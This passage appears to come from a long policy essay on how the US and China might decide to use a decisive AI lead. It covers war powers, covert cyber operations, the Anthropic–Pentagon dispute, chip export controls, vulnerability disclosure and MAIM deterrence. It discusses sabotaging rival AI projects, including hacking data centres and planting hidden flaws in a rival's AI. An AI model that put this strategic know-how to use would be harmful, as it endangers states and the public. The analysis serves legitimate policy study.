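Finally, there is only one atomic monopoly to learn from. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that policymakers want lessons from the past, while good historians are wary of generalising from it. The cautious policy also looks wiser because the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but Preble and Ruiz describe a crisis in which only one person's judgement prevented one. If Whitlark is right that leaders' own beliefs matter so much, Truman's refusal owed a good deal to his, and another president might have chosen differently. Symington, who ran for president in 1960, wanted to bomb the Soviet Union if it joined the Korean War.

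## Who would decide, and under what law

### When Washington would find out

Suppose the company in the opening case is American. Its engineers find that their newest model, which nobody outside the company has used, can break into almost any network. No federal law requires them to tell the government. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give officials 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this voluntary scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or officials define the covered models too narrowly.

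Another gap is that the 30 days come before a release, so a company that keeps its best model to itself, as in the opening case, may never have to decide whether to take part. The first official to read about such a model might work for California, because a 2025 state law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

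In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means no court can enforce it.

The US government would probably hear about the model anyway. Officials already buy these companies' products, researchers talk, and a chief executive might want help keeping spies out. But the company would choose when to call and how to describe the model. It might exaggerate the model's abilities to win a government contract, or play them down for fear of a takeover. Under the June order, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the White House's cyber and science advisers are in charge of designing the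 tests, which concentrate on hacking. They would probably see the results before any diplomat did, and might think of the model first as a cyberweapon.

### What the government can demand of the company

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best guide to what happens next. Most of the details here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

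American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

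Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

The courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The appeals court had declined in April to suspend the label, and MeriTalk quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A company's legal protection may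 therefore be weakest in a crisis, when the government most wants the company's model.

Anthropic took a considerable risk to defend its two restrictions, but neither would have stopped the Pentagon from hacking a rival's data centres. The restrictions were also only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

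Trump has since tried to prevent any company from gaining such control. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or significantly change an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

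A company has more power before it hands the model over. In the opening case, the model is still on the company's own computers and only its engineers know how to run it. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers, but it is unsettled whether he could use it to make a company retrain a model or hand over one it has never sold. He could not use it to make reluctant engineers do good work. The California judge also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic straight after labelling it a risk, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in August. Having the best model evidently gives a company some bargaining power, even with a government that is trying to punish it as a warning to others.

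The government can stop a company more easily than it can make it help. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to both models. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible. The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description. A similar order could keep a new capability inside the country within hours, but it could also lock out many of the researchers who built that capability, and so shorten the lead the order was meant to protect.

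### Open use of force

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Presidents have long claimed that Article II, which makes them commander-in-chief, lets them use limited force without Congress's approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends armed forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop using them there within 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can take up to 30 more days if the forces need it to withdraw safely.

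Government lawyers have found ways around these limits. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", partly because no American ground troops were involved and Libyan forces could do little to hit back. In 2018, the Trump administration argued that air strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. In 2025, the second Trump administration saw no need for approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and justified the bombing partly as the defence of another country. Patell and Guest expect that a president could likewise justify an AI attack as help for an ally.

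Suppose that an AI in a Virginia data centre spends three days wrecking the computers in a rival's data centres. No soldier leaves the country and nobody shoots at an American. The president's lawyers could argue that no armed forces have entered hostilities, so no report is due. If the president did send one at the 48-hour deadline, the operation would be two-thirds over, and it would end long before the 60-day limit.

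The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, would have updated the rules but left the same gap. It defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

This reasoning justifies sabotage much more easily than a disarming strike on China, which almost any lawyer would call war. The Obama administration's lawyers also relied on the low risk that the Libyan operation would escalate, and an attack on another country's nuclear forces might carry the highest risk of escalation of any military action.

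But someone would have to enforce the law in time. Courts have usually refused to rule when members of Congress sue over military action. Congress can pass a resolution to stop the president, but the president can veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2020, Trump vetoed a resolution limiting his power to fight Iran, and the Senate failed to override him. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), the president alone has the authority to launch nuclear weapons, at least as far as the public knows.

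### Covert action and secret weapons

A president who wants to hide America's part in an attack can order a covert action. Section 3093 of Title 50 of the US Code defines this as an activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the US role becoming apparent. The president must sign a "finding" that the action supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. The two congressional intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the operation begins.

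In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit this notice to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. After 180 days, the president can extend the restriction by telling the eight that the circumstances still apply. The president can also tell no one in Congress in advance and explain why later, "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

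A president has stretched that phrase before. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. It rewrote the law in 1991 but kept the phrase.

Even when the president informs the eight leaders, they have no vote. They can object in private and threaten to cut off funding later. That might sway a president who was already unsure, but it would not legally delay the operation.

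Since 2018, secret military operations in cyberspace have legally counted as traditional military activity, so they fall outside the covert action law and need no finding. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. This looks like the easiest legal route for an attack on a rival's AI project, because it needs no finding and Congress may not hear of the attack until the damage is done.

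Different rules determine who knows that a new weapon exists. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive technology in special access programmes and reports on them to Congress under section 119 of Title 10. The defence secretary can leave information out of these reports and give it only to the chair, the senior minority member and two staff members of each relevant committee. These rules don't authorise anyone to use the weapon, but under them Congress could debate a war with China while almost none of its members knew what the United States could do. In 1945, Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president.

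Autonomous weapons need further approval inside the Pentagon. Under the directive in force in mid-2026, three senior officials must agree before development begins and three before the weapon goes into use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement for an "urgent military need". The Pentagon then has 30 days to tell Congress, so the three-day operation could be over almost four weeks before Congress learns of the waiver.

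### Who is supposed to be planning for this

Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe its tasks:

- to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including AGI
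- to forecast how AI could develop into AGI
- to work out what it would do to military operations, training and budgets
- to propose safeguards that keep people in charge of decisions and prevent misuse
- to assess what adversaries might do with AGI and how to counter them.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June, no public information showed whether it existed. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce it, so the silence is only weak evidence of neglect. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before it reports. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on it. Basumallik and colleagues think such attention from Congress could keep busy officials from handing the work to subordinates.

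Even if the committee does its work well, it might not answer the question in the opening case. Its tasks cover how the Pentagon should adopt AGI and what to do if an adversary has it. They don't include deciding when the United States should use a lead against a rival, though the work on safeguards could extend to that question.

A separate Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and apply it to the department's major systems by January 2028. The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in research or testing. A model that 12 planners use to prepare a first strike would not count as a major system.

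The Pentagon also has few people to enforce its existing rules. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A month earlier, Hegseth had told the department that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who take that seriously will hesitate to delay a new system for a committee review.

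### How China would decide

Outsiders know far less about how Chinese leaders would make this decision. On paper, China's legislature decides questions of war and peace, but in practice it approves what the Communist Party's leaders send it. Xi Jinping leads both the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which is the party's highest body, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. China's constitution gives the commission's chairman overall responsibility for its work, so he does not need to win a vote.

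When the party filled the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission in 2022, Xi was the only person who sat on both. A general who thought an AI attack would succeed and an economic official who thought it would ruin China's trade might therefore never meet to debate it, and each would have to persuade Xi.

By the end of January 2026, Xi had removed or put under investigation five of the six officers who joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022. The one who remained, Zhang Shengmin, had made his career partly by investigating other officers. Hardly anyone is left with the standing to oppose an attack. Xi may also have less reason to trust what his commanders tell him about their weapons.

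Chinese companies have much less room to refuse than Anthropic had. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and many private companies have Communist Party committees. The government can also punish their owners in ways that no court is likely to reverse. In 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to start, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. An AI company that received an order from the armed forces would be very unlikely to sue. It could still exaggerate its results, hide its problems or work slowly, and officials who know less about the technology than the company's engineers might not notice.

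China's leaders could hear of a breakthrough quickly. Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek openly aims to build AGI, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and another with Xi a month later. How the leaders would interpret the news is harder to judge. The Politburo called for attention to AGI in April 2023, but the government's main AI plan of 2025, AI Plus, is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

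If that is right, China might be slow to recognise a decisive lead even if it had one. But public plans are weak evidence about secret military projects, and leaders can change their minds. An American breakthrough, or a demonstration by a Chinese company, could make AGI a much higher priority within weeks.

### Where someone could stop an attack

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The company can delay telling officials | The company can delay, at more risk to its owners |
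| Access to the model | The company can refuse and sue | The company can stall or hide problems |
| Permission | Congress can object, often too late | Senior party leaders can object, if they dare |
| Carrying out the order | Officers and engineers can refuse or resign | Officers can stall or misreport |
| Afterwards | Courts, Congress, the press and voters can react | Rivals in the party can turn on the leader |

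In the United States, the company's power to stop an attack would be greatest before the government has the model. After that, a president determined to act quickly and in secret has to persuade only a few subordinates. Congress, courts and voters have most of their power after the attack.

Those subordinates could still refuse. Military officers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, but they would have to judge an unfamiliar operation quickly, perhaps with a government lawyer telling them it was legal. A president can also replace people who refuse. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor the same evening.

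An engineer who understands a new AI system is harder to replace than a lawyer. If an attack needs ten such engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one refuses. If AI takes over most of the work and the attack needs only three, that chance falls to 27%.

### Whether concentrated power decides faster

China might not act on a lead faster than the United States, even though fewer people there have to agree. In the Korean War, it was slower to commit forces. After North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, Truman committed American air and naval forces within two days and ground troops within five, without a vote in Congress. When North Korea asked China for troops on 1 October, Mao Zedong wanted to send them, but most of his colleagues had doubts. He told Stalin that he would not send them for now, changed his mind, paused again when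 Soviet air support looked uncertain, and sent his army across the border on 19 October.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mao, because Truman already had troops in Japan, while Mao was about to fight a country with nuclear weapons. But an AI leader would face that danger too, and Mao's authority did not make his decision any easier.

When a decision depends on one person, that person can also delay it. Trump was due to sign his order on AI testing on 21 May 2026, with technology executives at the White House. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a revised version 12 days later. A delay of that length could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, though it hardly matters for a voluntary testing scheme.

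The disputes with Anthropic show how fast the American government can move when the president has decided. Trump cut the company off the day after it refused the Pentagon's terms, while the California court took six months to rule on whether he had broken the law. A three-day attack would be over long before any judge reviewed it.

For a short, secret cyberattack, an American president might need agreement from almost as few people as Xi would. The two systems differ more over a full year, which is how long the lead in the opening case should last. A president who wanted a longer campaign would face lawsuits, hearings, resignations and perhaps an election. Xi would face few of these, but he might be the last to learn that the AI did not work as well as his officials had told him.

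## What today's leaders do with the lead they have

The United States has led China in AI for years, so its government and companies have already had to decide what to do with a small lead. They have mostly withheld technology, which is the mildest way to use a lead against a rival, with conquest the most extreme. They have often changed their minds about how much to withhold.

### Keeping chips from China

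Three weeks before the first controls on AI chips, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named "protecting our technology advantages" as an aim of the Biden administration. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as it could. Since then the controls have moved in both directions:

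| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the best AI chips and the machines to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Added the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's newer chip for China | Tighter |
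| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended controls to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
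| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

Nvidia and its allies in the Trump administration won the arguments over selling the H20 and H200 chips to China. They said that if American companies did not sell there, Huawei would, and Chinese developers would learn to do without American technology. Officials more worried about security won the argument over Nvidia's best chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior advisers talked Trump out of discussing sales of the newer Blackwell chips with Xi Jinping in October 2025.

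China got the United States to suspend its September 2025 rule on half-owned companies by imposing sweeping controls on rare earths. The two governments agreed to suspend both measures, and the Federal Register (2025) notice suspended the American rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

The January 2026 rule still gives "technological superiority" as a goal, but in a more modest form than Sullivan's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) says its conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. Under one condition, a company may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would increase China's end-of-2025 computing capacity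 by about a quarter.

The rule was also inconsistent, because a Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, but officials would still normally refuse one for its data centre in Singapore. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China needed licences wherever they were. But these companies could still rent chips in someone else's data centre.

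The latest rule, in force since 19 November, targets rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 760 H200s, less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. While it tightens controls on chips, it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control category for the weights of AI models.

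Morrison Foerster, a law firm, sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls despite "fits and starts". That is fair for the whole period since 2022, but controls loosened for most of 2025 and early 2026. Davidson argued that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only if it blocked sales that made its own companies richer. The H200 decision suggests that the United States would find it hard to block such sales, at least while its lead seems safe and the sales are worth billions.

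### Who gets the strongest models

American companies also withhold their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. In April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Limiting access is meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

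Neither company sells its models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies controlled from such countries, wherever those companies operate. A bank or ministry in any other foreign country needs an American company's approval to use the restricted version. Segal warns that AI companies could also cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Even allies cannot count on access, since the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, British as well as Chinese.

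The people left out still get some of the benefit. If an approved company fixes a flaw in a web browser, users in Tehran can install the update too. They also don't have to wait long for a comparable model, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within four to seven months.

But Anthropic's terms had let the Pentagon use Claude for hacking, so a rival's leaders may not see giving the best hacking models only to trusted users as a safety measure. Leaders in Beijing could see it as giving those models to the American armed forces.

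### Whether to exploit a weakness or fix it

A government shows more about its intentions when it discovers a weakness it could secretly use against rivals. If an American agency finds a flaw in a popular phone, it can tell the manufacturer, whose fix will protect Chinese generals as well as American ones. Or it can keep quiet, read the Chinese generals' messages, and hope nobody else finds the flaw.

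The US government decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, the review board has members from the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, plus the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, acts as the secretariat. The board weighs:

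- how many people rely on the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether anyone can fix it
- what the flaw would be worth for intelligence, police work or military operations
- how industry would react if it learned that the government had kept quiet
- how other governments would react.

Board members try to agree, and vote if they can't. An agency that loses can appeal. Each year the board reviews any flaw it has kept secret. The charter says disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but it also lets agreements with companies or foreign partners limit what the government may disclose.

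The NSA's best-known mistake shows why the board asks whether others might find a flaw. The agency reportedly used a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May 2017, attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across England.

### The December 2026 discoveries

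On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

The two companies went to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms, described their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

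Other technology companies heard about the findings before the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older methods, was at risk. The Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

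Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. He said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". It is unclear whether Britain received the method or only a warning, and what other allies were told is not public.

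The public warnings were confusing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA also urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Cryptocurrencies plunged. By the end of the week, the companies and the government were coordinating their statements, and an official had assured Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that nobody needed to hoard food.

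By telling everyone to switch, the NSA encouraged its own targets to protect themselves. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have said nothing, so its advice is evidence that the US government gave weight to defence.

However, a government can warn people about a weakness and still exploit it against those who are slow to fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. New cryptography also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. The NSA warned in its notice that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later, and American agencies can do the same.

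Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA has the companies' methods, whether those methods are practical enough for spying, or whether any agency has used them. The government also hasn't disclosed whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process played any part. Its charter mainly deals with flaws in products and systems, which a manufacturer can fix, whereas replacing a widely used mathematical method takes years.

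Protecting one's own systems while keeping the method of attack secret has a precedent. In the 1970s, IBM researchers working on a US encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the technique secret. Academic researchers published it about 15 years later.

That kind of secrecy is risky when a rival may soon make the same discovery. Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret software flaws each year, which gives a flaw a 79% chance of staying secret for four years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 30%, the chance would fall to 24%. Two American companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though perhaps not the same ones, and they noted in their statement that "American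 labs are not the only research labs". So the United States had a selfish reason to warn people, and would have much less reason if it were years ahead.

### What leaders say they want

President Trump says the United States must win the AI race. His July 2025 AI plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but most of it is about building data centres, cutting regulation and selling American AI abroad, and it does not cover what the United States would do to a defeated rival. Basu summarises Trump's terms for the AI companies at the White House in September 2026 as press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The accord they signed there has "super intelligence" in its name, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is the name Trump prefers for AI, so it is little evidence of his plans for superintelligence.

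Trump has also negotiated with China. In May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. By November, the two countries had the hotline for AI incidents that Amodei welcomed. These steps build on Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They are useful, but the hotline does not limit what either side may do with a lead. CNAS wants more such diplomacy, and also wants Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

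Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's more detailed November plan "regulatory capture". The executives were willing to give up some of America's lead, but they have given up little so far because they want governments to make everyone slow down together. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to persuade investors that they were growing fast.

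RAND's strategy of September 2026, called "Freedom of Action", advises the United States not to commit itself yet. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it, the government should do four things: help people and AI systems live together safely, build tools to monitor AI at home and abroad, modernise the national security agencies, and prepare citizens, companies and officials for crises. RAND compares this with seven more definite strategies, which would treat rivals very differently:

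| Strategy | What the United States would do | What would happen to rivals' AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others | They would have to stop or fall behind |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with China and others | They would join a shared project |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and incident reports | They would continue |
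| Moratorium | Seek a global halt that everyone can verify | They would stop, as would America's |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop everyone else's | They would stop, or the United States might destroy them |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements in case all else fails | They would continue |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and competition to make AI safe | They would continue |

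The choice depends on five things nobody yet knows: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to build, whether people can live safely alongside it, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, and whether one country can suppress another's AI programme. RAND says that a unilateral strategy "may be sensible" if the United States can gain a decisive advantage and keep it. It recommends that the government keep the option of domination open until it knows more. RAND's paper is advice, not official policy. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the actual American strategy is closest to acceleration.

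### From a small lead to a decisive one

All this is weak evidence of what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. It couldn't overpower China today, so a government that wanted to dominate China would behave in much the same way as one that didn't. Suppose someone puts the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage to try to dominate China at 30%, and thinks that a government with such ambitions would have had a 40% chance of allowing H200 sales, compared with 60% for a government without them. Learning of the sales should lower their estimate only to about 22%, and the tighter rules of November might raise it again.

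China can also still retaliate against American pressure. The United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies partly because it needed Chinese rare earths. A leading country whose AI had found substitutes would not have to make that concession.

American officials may not believe they hold anything decisive. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for their paper on AI and security, and none felt confident that they could predict AI's effects or knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee said the problem was a "visceral belief gap", not a lack of information. Officials who seem restrained today might want more aggressive action once they were convinced, as the believers in RAND's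 exercises did.

The public record also leaves out anything that has stayed secret. The world learned about Stuxnet because the worm spread beyond its target. If American hackers had secretly ruined a Chinese training run last year, the engineers might still think a fault in their own software was the cause.

A harder test of restraint would be a discovery that rivals were unlikely to match for years, that worked against them but not the United States, and that officials could use undetected. The December weaknesses differed in at least one important way, because American banks, companies and government agencies were exposed to them too.

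## Whether rivals would attack first

The country leading in AI may have to fight even if it means no harm, because rivals who fear its AI have a reason to attack before the AI is ready. Such an attack could end any debate in the leading country about restraint, since few presidents would hold back after one.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the risk of such an attack depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can actually do. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm China, China's leaders would have as much reason to strike if they thought an American AI was about to do it as they would if it were true. They would not attack in response to a real threat that they didn't believe in.

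Even frightened leaders may decide against attacking. Mueller points out that governments have always been hostile to each other, yet they rarely go to war. China might prefer to wait for the United States to reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, bombing American labs would destroy research that China hoped to copy.

Mueller advises the US government not to exaggerate what AGI could do, but admits that AI companies have strong reasons to do so because exaggeration attracts investment. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that it seems crazy to keep officials uninformed about how powerful AI may become, but that officials who understand this may be more willing to attack a rival's project.

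Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments may misjudge each other's progress. She concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage's view that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety counts against this. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a country that fears sabotage has good reason to keep its progress secret.

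### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea, which goes roughly like this:

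1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. If it lost control of the system instead, its rivals would be in danger too.
3. The rivals could not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
4. They would therefore disable the project before it succeeded.
5. Expecting this, states would avoid open bids for dominance and might agree to inspect each other's projects.

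A rival would probably begin its sabotage with hacking and escalate towards missile strikes if the leader carried on, making clear at each step that it was willing to go further. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden flaws in American AI, or claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its system in weapons.

Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM soon after it appeared. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. AI will improve through many small steps, so there will be no obvious moment to attack. Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger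 balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also argues that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM does not. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Delaney notes that the United States could add computing capacity gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a fight, and that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

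The threat might also be too weak. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10, stopping is worth nothing, and a country whose project is destroyed wastes 1. If rivals have a probability *q* of destroying the project, racing is worth

10(1 − *q*) − *q*,

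which is positive unless *q* is above about 91%. To deter the leader, rivals would have to be nearly certain of success or do far more damage than wrecking the project.

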